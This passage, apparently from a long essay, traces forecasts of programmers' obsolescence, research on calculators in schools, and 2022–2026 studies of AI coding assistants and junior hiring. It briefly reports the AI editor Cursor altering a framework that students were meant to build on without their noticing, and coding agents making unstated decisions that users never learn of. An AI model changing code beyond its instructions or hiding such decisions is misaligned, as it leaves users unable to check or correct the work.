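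Programmers who already had jobs were probably in a good position, because they had little to learn. The man in the 1957 example needed a one-day course and a manual. He already knew how to break a problem into steps and find errors in the results. A routine clerk in one of Weinberg's offices needed months to become a programmer, if the company accepted her at all.

### Forecasts of the end of programmers

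COBOL raised hopes that managers would no longer depend on programmers. Because the language resembled English, managers might be able to read programs and replace their programmers with cheaper staff, according to a review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) of a book by Ensmenger. Hopper's sample program shows why readable sentences were not enough. It compares a list of stock with a list of prices and copies any product without a price to a separate file. A manager could follow the sentence that does this, but somebody first had to realise that a product might have no price and decide what should happen to it. COBOL became a widely used business language, and companies hired programmers to write it.

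The sociologist Philip Kraft made a different prediction in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He argued that managers were breaking programming into simple pieces, as factories had done with manual work, so that a few people would design software and many low-skilled workers would write it. Employment figures cannot refute a claim about skill and control, but job titles offer some evidence against it. In official statistics, a "computer programmer" mainly turns other people's designs into code, while a "software developer" also does the designing. By DeLong's figures, the number of programmers has fallen since 1995 while the number of developers has grown. Employers mostly wanted people who could both design and code.

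James Martin, a prominent computing consultant, predicted a shortage of programmers in *Application Development Without Programmers*, published in the early 1980s. He expected the number of computers to grow so much faster than the number of programmers that users would have to build their own applications, with tools for querying data and generating reports. Users did take over much of this work, especially with spreadsheets. But companies kept hiring programmers, because more computers meant more demand for software of every kind, and the shortage he predicted encouraged more people to become programmers.

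In the 1980s vendors also sold computer-aided software engineering tools, which generated some or all of a system's code from diagrams that designers drew. IBM announced an ambitious version, AD/Cycle, in 1989 and abandoned it within a few years. A diagram precise enough to generate a whole program has to specify the same details as the program, so drawing it saved less work than the vendors had hoped. Diagramming tools remained in use as an aid to design.

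As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, such tools made code easier to write but left people to work out exactly what the program should do.

### Early programs that wrote programs

Researchers in artificial intelligence tried to automate some of this remaining work. In *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) got two of these early systems running again from printed listings. Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, did much of the work. It extended an interpreter for one of the old languages, built substitutes for missing parts of a 1980s computer, and debugged both systems until their output matched the historical record. This took about six hours of machine time.

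Herbert Simon wrote the Heuristic Compiler in 1961 to study how people program, and did not claim it was practical. The user described what the memory should hold before and after a routine ran. The system found a difference between the two descriptions, looked for an operation that would reduce it, and then dealt with any remaining difference. It had only two such operations, loading a symbol and replacing a symbol. In Simon's main example, the system had to put the symbol for "minus" in a particular memory cell, and it produced two working instructions, one to load the symbol and one to store it.

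The system could also start from a phrase such as "insert at end of value list", but only by adapting a routine it already contained for the same kind of operation. When a step brought no improvement, the system stopped without trying another route. In the re-run it failed even on the "minus" example, because the listing described that task in both ways and the system always started with the phrase. It succeeded after the researchers deleted the phrase.

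KBEmacs, built at MIT and working by 1984, was meant as a practical assistant. Its developers believed that experienced programmers build programs from familiar patterns, which the developers called clichés. One cliché was successive approximation, which starts with a guess and improves it until it is good enough. To write a square-root program, the user named this cliché and then filled in its parts in stylised English. The first guess was 1. Each new guess was the average of the old guess and the number divided by the old guess. The program stopped when the square of the guess was within 0.0001 of the number.

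For the square root of 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142157, and the square of the last one is close enough to 2. KBEmacs generated the same program in 2026 as in 1984, and that program returned 1.4142157. The user supplied all the mathematics, while KBEmacs wrote the loop, kept track of the variables and fitted the pieces together.

KBEmacs's library was far too small for everyday use. Its developer, Richard Waters, put it at a few dozen clichés and thought a practical tool would need many hundreds. In a self-test from December 1984, three of six command sequences failed. Shrager and colleagues suggest that a language model is, loosely, a vast library of clichés learned from enormous amounts of code. People can't inspect that library as they could the one in KBEmacs, but it removed the shortage of programming knowledge that had limited both earlier systems.

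### Decisions that nobody specified

The main objection to treating compilers as a guide to AI is that a compiler starts from a complete specification. A FORTRAN statement specifies what the program must calculate, and the same compiler turns the same program into the same instructions every time. Hopper claimed in 1952 that she could make a computer do anything that she could "completely define". Requests to a coding agent are seldom that complete. If a shop owner asks for a program that prices the stock, the agent has to decide how to handle a product with no price. The owner may never learn that the agent made this decision, and the agent may decide differently if given the same request again.

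Defenders of the comparison can reply that each new language also took over decisions that programmers had regarded as their own. The 704 had three index registers, which programs used to step through lists of numbers, and choosing what to keep in them took skill. FORTRAN's compiler simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, then assigned the registers accordingly. Backus recalls that he and his colleagues were "often astonished" by the resulting code, which was efficient but rearranged the work in ways they would not have thought of. SQL later took over the choice of how to search a database. Programmers therefore accepted long ago that they would not know exactly which instructions the machine was running.

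The reply is right that programmers gave up real decisions, but those decisions were about how to compute an answer. Apart from small rounding differences, a poor choice made the program slower without changing its results. A coding agent's choice about how to handle missing prices, by contrast, changes what customers pay. To check that choice, somebody has to know what the shop wants, and there is no standard answer to compare it with.

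People can keep such decisions by writing more detailed requests and tests that the agent's code must pass. Shrager and colleagues describe combining the two as much of the craft of using today's assistants. The division of labour can still move, as Simon expected in 1984, when he proposed to software engineers that they start with systems that worked interactively with people, then gradually shift the boundary between what the person thinks about and what the computer does. Compilers took over the details of the machine, and agents are now taking over some decisions about the program's behaviour, which programmers kept throughout the decades when their numbers grew.

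## Arithmetic by hand after the pocket calculator

Most people no longer do arithmetic by hand at work, just as most programmers no longer write machine code, but schools still teach children to multiply and divide on paper. In making his case for coding by hand as a form of exercise, Baquero assumes that a skill can be worth learning after employers stop paying for it. Arithmetic is a good test of that assumption because researchers have spent fifty years measuring how calculators affect pupils.

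### The classroom debate

A pocket calculator could cost several hundred dollars in the early 1970s. Hack Education (2015), in a history of the calculator in schools, mentions a 1975 claim that there was already one calculator for every nine Americans. Pupils who had one at home would use it for homework whatever their school decided.

In 1974 a journal for mathematics teachers surveyed a sample of teachers, mathematicians and laypeople on seven statements. *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974) gives the percentages, five of which appear below, but not the number of respondents.

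| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Calculators will allow more realistic problems and so increase motivation | 96% |
| Speed and accuracy in arithmetic are still essential for many workers and consumers | 84% |
| Weak arithmetic is a significant barrier to learning theory and applications | 61% |
| Teaching should concentrate on arithmetic until pupils master it | 48% |
| Every grade 7 pupil should have a calculator throughout secondary school | 28% |

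Some of the objections to calculators no longer hold. One person pointed out that "One doesn't carry his pocket calculator around at all times", which stopped being true once people carried mobile phones. But another argued that someone who is unsure of a procedure can't concentrate on the theory behind it, and researchers are still working on that question.

Supporters said that calculators would let children tackle problems too long to do on paper, and that lessons should put more weight on estimating whether an answer is reasonable. Deedee Pendleton's *Calculators in the Classroom* (1975) contains an unintended example of why estimating matters. It opens with a boy aged seven years and three months who used his father's calculator to work out his age in seconds, and gives the answer as 1 billion, 296 million. That is about 41 years, and the right figure is about 229 million seconds. The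 error may have been the boy's or the magazine's, but nobody caught it before publication.

By the late 1980s a basic calculator cost less than $10, yet only 20 to 50 per cent of elementary classes used them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. In one California classroom, nine-year-olds used calculators to plan a restaurant meal for $25, including tax and tip. David Pagni, a professor of education, thought that a class might spend six weeks of the year on a single operation, and that cutting back on long division could free four of those weeks for logic or statistics. John Saxon, whose company sold back-to-basics textbooks, replied that children needed years of drill to develop the number sense that makes a calculator useful. An opinion piece in Education Week (1987) called pencil-and-paper exercises a relic of the time when people "were the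 computing machines of the day", as the lowest tier of de Prony's staff had been.

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) recommended calculators for every grade in 1980. Examination boards were less consistent. The College Board allowed calculators in its Advanced Placement calculus exam in 1983, banned them a year later as unfair to students who had none, and required them a decade after that. When the SAT, a college admissions test, first allowed calculators in 1994, 87 per cent of students brought one. California banned them from its statewide tests in 1997.

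### What the calculator studies compared

The most influential evidence came from Ray Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), a dissertation that he and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, turned into a widely cited article in 1986. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies by putting them on one scale. For each comparison, the researcher divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. If a class with calculators averages 73, a class without them averages 70 and the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 0.2, and an average pupil in the first class would outscore about 58 per cent of the second.

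Hembree extracted 529 effects of calculator use from 79 research reports covering kindergarten to grade 12. Average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons became better at arithmetic and problem-solving with pencil and paper. They also liked mathematics more and had more confidence in their ability. The exception was grade 4, where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. Howard (1992) recounts that NCTM reaffirmed its policy after the 1986 article and in 1989 recommended that all students in all grades have calculators.

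The evidence is less solid than 529 effects might suggest, because each report supplied almost seven on average, often from the same children. About half of the studies found no significant difference on their own. The grade 4 result is also hard to interpret. Nine- and ten-year-olds are usually still learning long multiplication and division, so a calculator may deprive them of practice they need. But the result could also be chance, which is more likely to produce an odd finding when a review examines a dozen grades separately.

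Aimee Ellington applied Hembree's method to 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) and published an article on the subject in 2003. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) summarise both reviews in *The calculator analogy*. Students who used calculators in both lessons and tests improved consistently, while those who used them only in lessons gained little and lost nothing. The second result is better evidence about hand skill, since a calculator in a test raises scores partly by doing the arithmetic. Gains were larger when teachers designed the course around the calculator than when pupils used it only for drill or for checking answers.

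Nearly all this evidence therefore concerns children who had calculators and still learned to calculate by hand. It can't show what happens to children who never learn. A proposal that NCTM published in 1999 came closer to dropping hand calculation. It called for calculators from kindergarten and for far more mental arithmetic in place of pencil-and-paper methods, so children would still have learned the arithmetic that people use for estimating.

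### Does fluency help with algebra?

One respondent in 1974 asked, "What electronic calculator helps factor trinomials?" To factor x² + 15x + 56, a pupil has to find two numbers that multiply to 56 and add up to 15. Someone who knows the multiplication table sees 7 and 8 almost at once and writes (x + 7)(x + 8). Someone who doesn't has to try 2 × 28 and 4 × 14 first, and may lose track of the problem. Modern software can factor the expression, but quick recall might still free attention for harder work.

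Pupils who are good at arithmetic tend to do well in later mathematics. In *Higher level domain specific skills in mathematics* (2023), basic arithmetic accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in secondary pupils' mathematics achievement. In an analysis of data from three American states, published by Achieve the Core, pupils one standard deviation above average in mathematics in grades 3 to 5 were later about half a standard deviation above average in algebra.

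Neither result proves that practising arithmetic improves algebra. Mathematics tests contain arithmetic, so some of the overlap is automatic, and able or hard-working children tend to do well at both arithmetic and algebra. *Examining the Differential Role of General and Specific Processing Speed* (2021) found that tests of fluency in subtraction and reading in grade 7 predicted grade 9 marks in mathematics, but also in Chinese and English, where quick subtraction is very unlikely to be the cause.

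Speed may not be the most useful part of arithmetic skill. Research cited in *Individual Differences in Implicit and Explicit Spatial Processing of Fractions* found that the best predictors of algebra were understanding fractions as relations between numbers and placing decimals correctly on a line. *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency*, a 2025 review by Nicole McNeil and colleagues, recommends teaching memorisation and reasoning strategies together, with timed practice only after children are accurate. Schools were still debating how to balance memorisation and reasoning when Education Week (2026) reported on the review.

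### Training as a signal or as a source of judgement

Students of science and engineering still work through calculus and linear algebra by hand, then use software for the rest of their careers. Brian Kihoon Lee's essay *Expertise in the Age of AI* (Modern Descartes, 2026) offers two explanations. The signalling hypothesis is that the courses identify people who can learn difficult things and persist for four years. The skills hypothesis is that struggling with the mathematics builds an intuition that people need to use the software well.

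If learning to code by hand mainly signals ability to employers, a student who skips it while others don't may lose job offers, but if everyone skipped it, employers could find another test and nothing would be lost. If it builds judgement, a generation that skipped it would use its tools worse.

Lee used to believe strongly in signalling and now gives each explanation about half the credit, because senior engineers get far more out of coding agents than junior ones do. Lee attributes much of this gap to the five or more years the seniors spent writing code by hand. But comparing seniors with juniors can't isolate the effect of writing code, because during those years the seniors also maintained old systems, dealt with customers and saw projects fail, and some of the weaker programmers left the field.

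An experiment could test whether learning a subject by hand builds skill or only sorts people by ability. Researchers would randomly assign beginners to learn by hand or with the tool from the start, then give everyone the tool and plant errors in its output. The hand-trained group should catch more of the errors if the training builds skill, and the groups should do equally well if it only sorts people. Hiring could provide evidence too. If the training is only a signal, employers who test applicants' ability directly should care less about it, but if it builds judgement, employers who value that judgement should still see a difference on the job.

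In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator that returned wrong answers to certain questions. In the first study it added 15 per cent to the right answer, giving 60 instead of 52 for 1994 minus 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 divided by 12. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they repeated the calculation or entered the right answer anyway. Only 20 of 94 calculator users did so on the subtraction, and 8 of 109 on the division. In the second study the calculator added 120 per cent. Some students saw the subtraction as a question about a grandmother's age, for which the calculator gave 114. This time 61 per cent of users were suspicious of the subtraction, but only 15 per cent of the division.

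Students with better numeracy noticed more often in all three studies. Offering gift cards for good performance raised numeracy scores but didn't make students more suspicious. The skills hypothesis predicts this pattern. But the researchers measured numeracy and did not teach it, so careful or clever students may be better at both numeracy and noticing.

A physics study comes closer to testing the training itself. According to *The potential role of algebraic fluency on physics exam scores* (2026), repeated practice of basic algebra may raise students' exam scores, but only on questions that need algebra and only for students who already did well on an algebra test. Such a gain would have to come from skill, because a signal of ability cannot improve an exam answer.

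### How a language model differs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said of chatbots in schools, "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". Voinea and colleagues accept part of the comparison, since the effect of either tool depends heavily on how teachers use it. They divide work with a tool into three stages: framing the problem, transforming the input and interpreting the result. A calculator does only the middle stage, so a person splitting a restaurant bill still has to decide which numbers to add and what to divide by. A language model can do all three. Its polished prose also encourages people to accept its answer, which can be wrong even when the request is well formed.

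Daniel Jackson, who teaches software development at MIT, argues in *LLMs are not calculators* (2025) that calculators replaced only a narrow skill. He points out that adults who can't do long division get by, and that calculators never took over estimating, which was always a separate ability. Language models write, summarise and design, and those skills are much harder to do without. Almost 80 per cent of students in his 2025 class seem to have used Cursor, an AI code editor, on an assignment for which the staff had advised against it. Cursor altered the framework they were supposed to build on, and they apparently didn't notice.

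This contrast is partly overstated, because people can still make mistakes when they use a predictable calculator, and the students in LaCour and colleagues' study accepted absurd results. Estimation catches only large mistakes. Because 12 × 600 is 7,200, dividing 6,766 by 12 must give less than 600, so 648 is wrong. But if someone types 6,776 by mistake, the answer is 564.67 instead of 563.83, and an estimate won't reveal the error.

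Programs are easier to check than essays. A programmer can run a program on inputs with known answers, compare the results exactly, and repeat the test after every change. Jackson accepts this and mentions that models might one day supply proofs of correctness. Coding agents now run tests and fix many of their own errors, so the mistakes of 2025 tools are a poor guide to how often people will encounter wrong code in the future.

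The wider scope of language models is harder to answer. Someone who divides 6,766 by 12 has already decided what to calculate, so a rough estimate is a useful check. Tests of a program can miss a case nobody thought to include, such as the shop's product with no price. Jackson likewise argues that a language model's answer can be wrong because of what it leaves out, and that omissions are hard to check. It is an open question whether writing code by hand teaches people to spot omissions.

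### Tools that build, keep or erode a skill

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), Olivia Guest classifies tools by how they affect their users' mental abilities.

| Guest's term | Effect on the skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Builds it | An abacus, whose users get better at mental arithmetic |
| Replacement | Leaves it unchanged | A calculator, for an adult who already knows arithmetic |
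| Displacement | Erodes it or prevents it from forming | A calculator, for a child who has not learned to add |

The calculator appears twice in the table because its effect depends on who uses it. Guest nevertheless classifies essay writing with language models as displacement for everyone. By the table's logic, an experienced writer should resemble the numerate adult, at least until the skill fades from disuse. Guest allows that adults may lose long division this way and that society tolerates it.

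Guest also counts the digital computer's effect on human computers as deskilling, which conflates the loss of a skill with the loss of demand for it. The women at Langley still knew how to calculate after the electronic machines arrived, but the skill gradually lost its market value.

The table suggests that the same AI coding assistant could leave an experienced engineer's ability intact while keeping a beginner from acquiring it. Experiments on learning to program with AI can test this directly. Hembree's results fit the idea only in part. Calculators seemed to harm children in grade 4, who are still learning the methods, but they did not seem to hurt children in the first three grades, even though those children are learning to add and subtract. Ordinary lessons may have protected the younger children, since they went on practising by hand.

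## Programmers' jobs since AI coding assistants

Changes in programmers' jobs have also affected beginners most so far. Since 2023 large firms have hired fewer junior software engineers, but there is little sign that AI has led them to dismiss existing staff, and the total number of software developers in the United States has kept rising. Weinberg's offices in the 1950s shrank in a similar way, mostly by leaving vacancies unfilled. It is hard to show how much of the fall in hiring AI caused, because interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended only months before the first assistants reached big companies.

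### A natural experiment with contract dates

The strongest evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). The paper tracks 5,414 multinational firms, which together employ 38 per cent of American programmers, as they bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. All the firms already used GitHub, a platform where teams store code and review each other's changes.

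Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that never did gives contradictory evidence on whether AI destroys jobs. Relative to the other firms, the buyers' technical hiring fell by 10 per cent after late 2022, but their technical workforce ended up nearly 7 per cent larger. Both figures mostly reflect the buyers' unusually fast hiring in 2021, which slowed sharply in 2022.

Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates when firms reviewed their contracts with GitHub. In a large firm, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve a new tool before programmers can install it. Regular contract reviews already brought these people together, so a firm whose review fell in February 2023 could add Copilot much more easily than one whose review fell in November. The dates came from GitHub's records for December 2022, a month before the business version of Copilot went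 on sale, so firms had agreed to them before they could buy it. The dates therefore worked rather like a lottery that pushed some firms to adopt earlier. A general downturn would have hit early and late firms in the same months, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

A year after its review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than a firm still waiting for a review. Its monthly hiring of technical workers, who include software, data and security engineers, was also 7.6 per cent lower.

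The 7.6 per cent fall is an average over all the reviewed firms, including those that bought nothing and those that would have bought Copilot anyway. Only about one firm in five adopted because of the review. If the review didn't affect hiring at the others, hiring at the firms that adopted because of it must have fallen several times as much as the average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly hiring at these firms fell by 29 per cent, which would take a firm from 55 new technical workers a quarter to 39.

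The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from a 61 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise. The average across all reviewed firms is more certain, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 14 per cent.

Raymond and Dillon also tested other explanations for the fall in hiring after a review. Reviewed firms did not hire fewer accountants, which counts against a general cut in office jobs. Reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, which counts against the idea that reviews merely coincided with yearly budget cuts. This second test is weak, because it followed firms for only two quarters, and the fall appeared mostly in the third and fourth quarters after a review. Job advertisements provide stronger evidence. Reviewed firms had 14 per cent fewer technical vacancies open, but the vacancies did not stay open any longer, so the firms wanted fewer people and were not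 simply struggling to find them.

### Junior engineers and their senior colleagues

To see which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon had a language model read job descriptions from before Copilot and estimate how much of each role consisted of writing, testing and explaining code. The estimated share was 47 per cent for software engineers and 5 per cent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products. Hiring fell in junior jobs with a high share of coding, but neither a junior grade nor a high share of coding predicted a fall on its own.

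Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40 per cent fewer junior software engineers. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical recruits went into roles with a lot of coding, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut that share to 52 per cent. Junior hiring for roles with less coding, such as systems engineering, showed no sign of falling.

Hiring of experienced software engineers did not fall detectably, but firms became choosier. Their new experienced recruits were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. Reviewed firms also hired 13 per cent fewer experienced engineers from outside. Experienced programmers who wanted to change employers therefore had fewer openings too, though their existing jobs were no less secure.

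AI can reduce firms' need for junior engineers even though beginners often gain the most speed from it in experiments. A tool that helps a junior engineer finish a small, well-defined task also lets a senior engineer finish it without a junior. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior jobs consist largely of such tasks, which a manager can specify, hand over and check separately, whereas senior jobs combine coding with designing systems and taking responsibility for the result. This fits Autor and Thompson's suggestion that basic coding counts as expert work only for juniors.

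The firms' technical workforce did not measurably shrink in the first year, and departures did not measurably increase. This is largely because the fall in hiring was small relative to the workforce. An average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6 per cent fewer would leave it only 16 people short after a year, or 2 per cent of its technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that headcount fell by 1.6 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is again an average over all reviewed firms. If the one in five that adopted because of the review accounted for all of the fall, their technical workforce would have shrunk by about 8 per cent. The data are too imprecise to confirm or exclude a fall of that size.

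### What the Copilot data leave out

Copilot accounts for only part of the fall in technical hiring. Average hiring at the 5,414 firms fell from 55.3 technical workers a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 per cent of that fall to Copilot. The low estimate applies the average effect of a review to every firm, while the high estimate assumes that every firm that bought Copilot reacted as strongly as the firms that bought it because of a review. Monthly hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7 per cent of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024.

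The results cover the first year after a review, in data that end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. The firms are also large and old, averaging 8,284 employees and 47 years in business. Smaller companies may have hired some of the juniors these firms turned away, or expanded faster because software had become cheaper to write. The employment figures come largely from LinkedIn profiles, which cover technical workers well but depend on people keeping them up to date.

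Microsoft owns GitHub, Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond had a fellowship from it. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, might welcome a finding that Copilot doesn't cause layoffs, but it has little to gain from a finding that Copilot cuts junior hiring by 40 per cent. A more practical worry is that outside researchers would need the company's help to check the work, because the contract dates come from GitHub's internal records.

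### More code, little more software

Copilot's effect on hiring would be easier to interpret if it were clear how much extra software AI coding tools produce. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard measured this at 718 firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using data from Jellyfish, which tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover the whole process, from lines of code to finished features, and run from January 2021 to March 2026, long enough to include coding agents as well as assistants.

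| Change after a firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | No significant change | No significant change |

For assistants, only the rise in commits is statistically significant. For agents, all three measures of coding rose clearly, yet the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent in completed work. Teams may have used the time they saved to take on bigger tasks, which a simple count of tasks would miss. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no increase in the average predicted time.

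Review delayed the extra code. Before a change goes into a product, another engineer usually has to read and approve it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and has just enough time to review them. With agents it writes 25, but the changes are harder to check, so each review takes 10 per cent longer and the team can review only 18. It then finishes less work than before, unless its engineers use some of the time they save on writing to review more changes. Similarly, Comrie's calculating machines at the Nautical Almanac made preparation a larger part of the work.

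Earlier data also show heavy use of AI with only a small gain in output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in 80 million contributions to GitHub. By December 2024, AI wrote about 30 per cent of the Python functions contributed by Americans. Developers who moved to that level of use made only 2.4 per cent more commits. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41 per cent of their code and the most experienced developers for 28 per cent, so heavy use of AI did not protect beginners from the fall in hiring.

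Where the review bottleneck has kept finished output from rising much, firms have little extra to sell, so the data to March 2026 can't be used to test the prediction that customers will buy enough cheaper software to create more programming jobs. The bottleneck also gives firms a reason to keep experienced engineers, who can judge other people's code, and less reason to hire juniors, who would add to the review queue.

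Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. Their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff and 13.8 per cent in its engineers. That is evidence against a collapse, but engineering jobs could still have fallen by 5 or 10 per cent. Their design is also weaker than Raymond and Dillon's, because it compares firms that chose to adopt at different times. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended mostly on how long each firm took over security checks and pilots. But Raymond and Dillon found that firms which adopted Copilot had been hiring faster beforehand, and a similar difference among Chen and Stratton's firms could hide job losses.

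### Workers aged 22 to 25

Payroll records run later into 2026 and cover many more occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The study ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

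The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs. The pattern also extends beyond programmers, since excluding computer occupations hardly changes it.

Evidence on how people use AI gives some support to the idea that it is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them together with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly worked with Claude.

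Pay has changed much less than employment. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, pay should rise if AI takes over a job's inexpert tasks and fall if it takes over the expert ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. The two effects may be cancelling out, or employers may be slow to change salaries. The figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income.

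### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Critics think much of this decline would have happened without AI. Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before those firms could buy Copilot and the same month the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then had more staff than they needed. From 2022, a tax rule also stopped American firms from immediately deducting software development costs, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

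Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Excluding technology firms made the gap only slightly smaller, which counts against both over-hiring and the tax rule as full explanations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap, but their measure of sensitivity came from earlier rate rises that mainly hit manufacturing and construction, so it may miss the effect on office work. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

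Their results are less secure on three other points.

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ many more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.
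- **Earlier trends.** Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, and part of their later decline only reversed that gain. The researchers estimate that the relative position of these occupations has fallen by 30 points since mid-2020, and that 13 of those points took it back to where it had been before the pandemic.
- **Other data.** The Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, when the payroll records show 13. The survey's margin of error includes zero.

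*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest revision, reports that estimates which allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the method used. The researchers therefore lead with the simple 19 per cent comparison, which they present as a description rather than proof that AI is the cause.

The contract-review study addresses the objection about interest rates better than the payroll data, because both groups of firms faced the same rate rises. Like the payroll data, it shows a decline in junior hiring. Together, the two studies make it likely that AI reduced entry-level hiring of programmers, but neither supports attributing the whole fall since 2022 to AI.

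### Counting programmers and developers

National totals are less alarming. Official statistics count computer programmers, who mainly write code, separately from software developers, who design programs and may also write them. The number of programmers and their job outlook come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. The other figures below come from its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026.

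| | Jobs | Median yearly pay, 2025 | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 (2025) | $135,980 | +10% by 2035 |
| Software testers and quality analysts | 187,600 (2025) | $104,300 | +6% by 2035 |
| Computer programmers | 121,200 (2024) | $100,390 | −6% by 2034 |

Both main totals are lower than DeLong's rough figures, but they show the same imbalance, with about 14 developers for every programmer. The Bureau expects developers to be in demand because AI products, robots and connected devices need software. But it has become less optimistic since an earlier projection, reported by Fortune (2025), of 17 per cent growth for developers between 2023 and 2033.

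Surveys of households find many more programmers than surveys of employers do, probably because many people call themselves programmers whatever their official title. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 422,000 full-time programmers in 2022, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025. The number fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it had also fallen by 30 per cent between 2000 and 2007, from 689,000 to 485,000. "Software developer" was already replacing "programmer" as a job title long before language models could write code.

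Official job totals also lag behind changes in employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) bases its May 2025 estimates on six rounds of employer surveys, the earliest from November 2022. Half of those rounds took place in 2022 or 2023, so a sudden fall in 2025 would show up only gradually. Clerical totals were similarly slow to show the first losses to computers.

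### Vacancies in 2026

Job advertisements respond faster, and they have partly recovered. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), American listings for software developers on the job site Indeed rose by almost 15 per cent between late February 2025 and October 2026, while listings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent. Developer listings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level.

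Senior roles made up 71 per cent of the growth in job listings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent, and some of these were also senior roles. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its 2024 level.

Newer figures from technology companies show weaker demand. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, November 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 of these companies worldwide. Indeed's listings cover American employers of every kind, so banks and manufacturers could be hiring developers while technology companies hold back. Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring because AI makes them easier to write. Some research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI led employers to post more jobs they were less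 serious about filling.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies often give a more dramatic account of AI's effect on jobs. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was making smaller teams possible. Narayanan and Kapoor examined this and other cases and concluded that AI was mostly a convenient excuse. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap blamed AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had demanded savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented-reality division rather than spread across its programmers. When the press attributed 3,000 cuts at the software company Intuit to AI, its chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI".

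Surveys suggest that employers often use AI as an excuse for job cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which 59 per cent of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that must report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 layoffs, or about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 25,000 in the state's notices. That share probably understates AI's role, because companies that promote their use of AI to investors may be less willing to report it on an official form.

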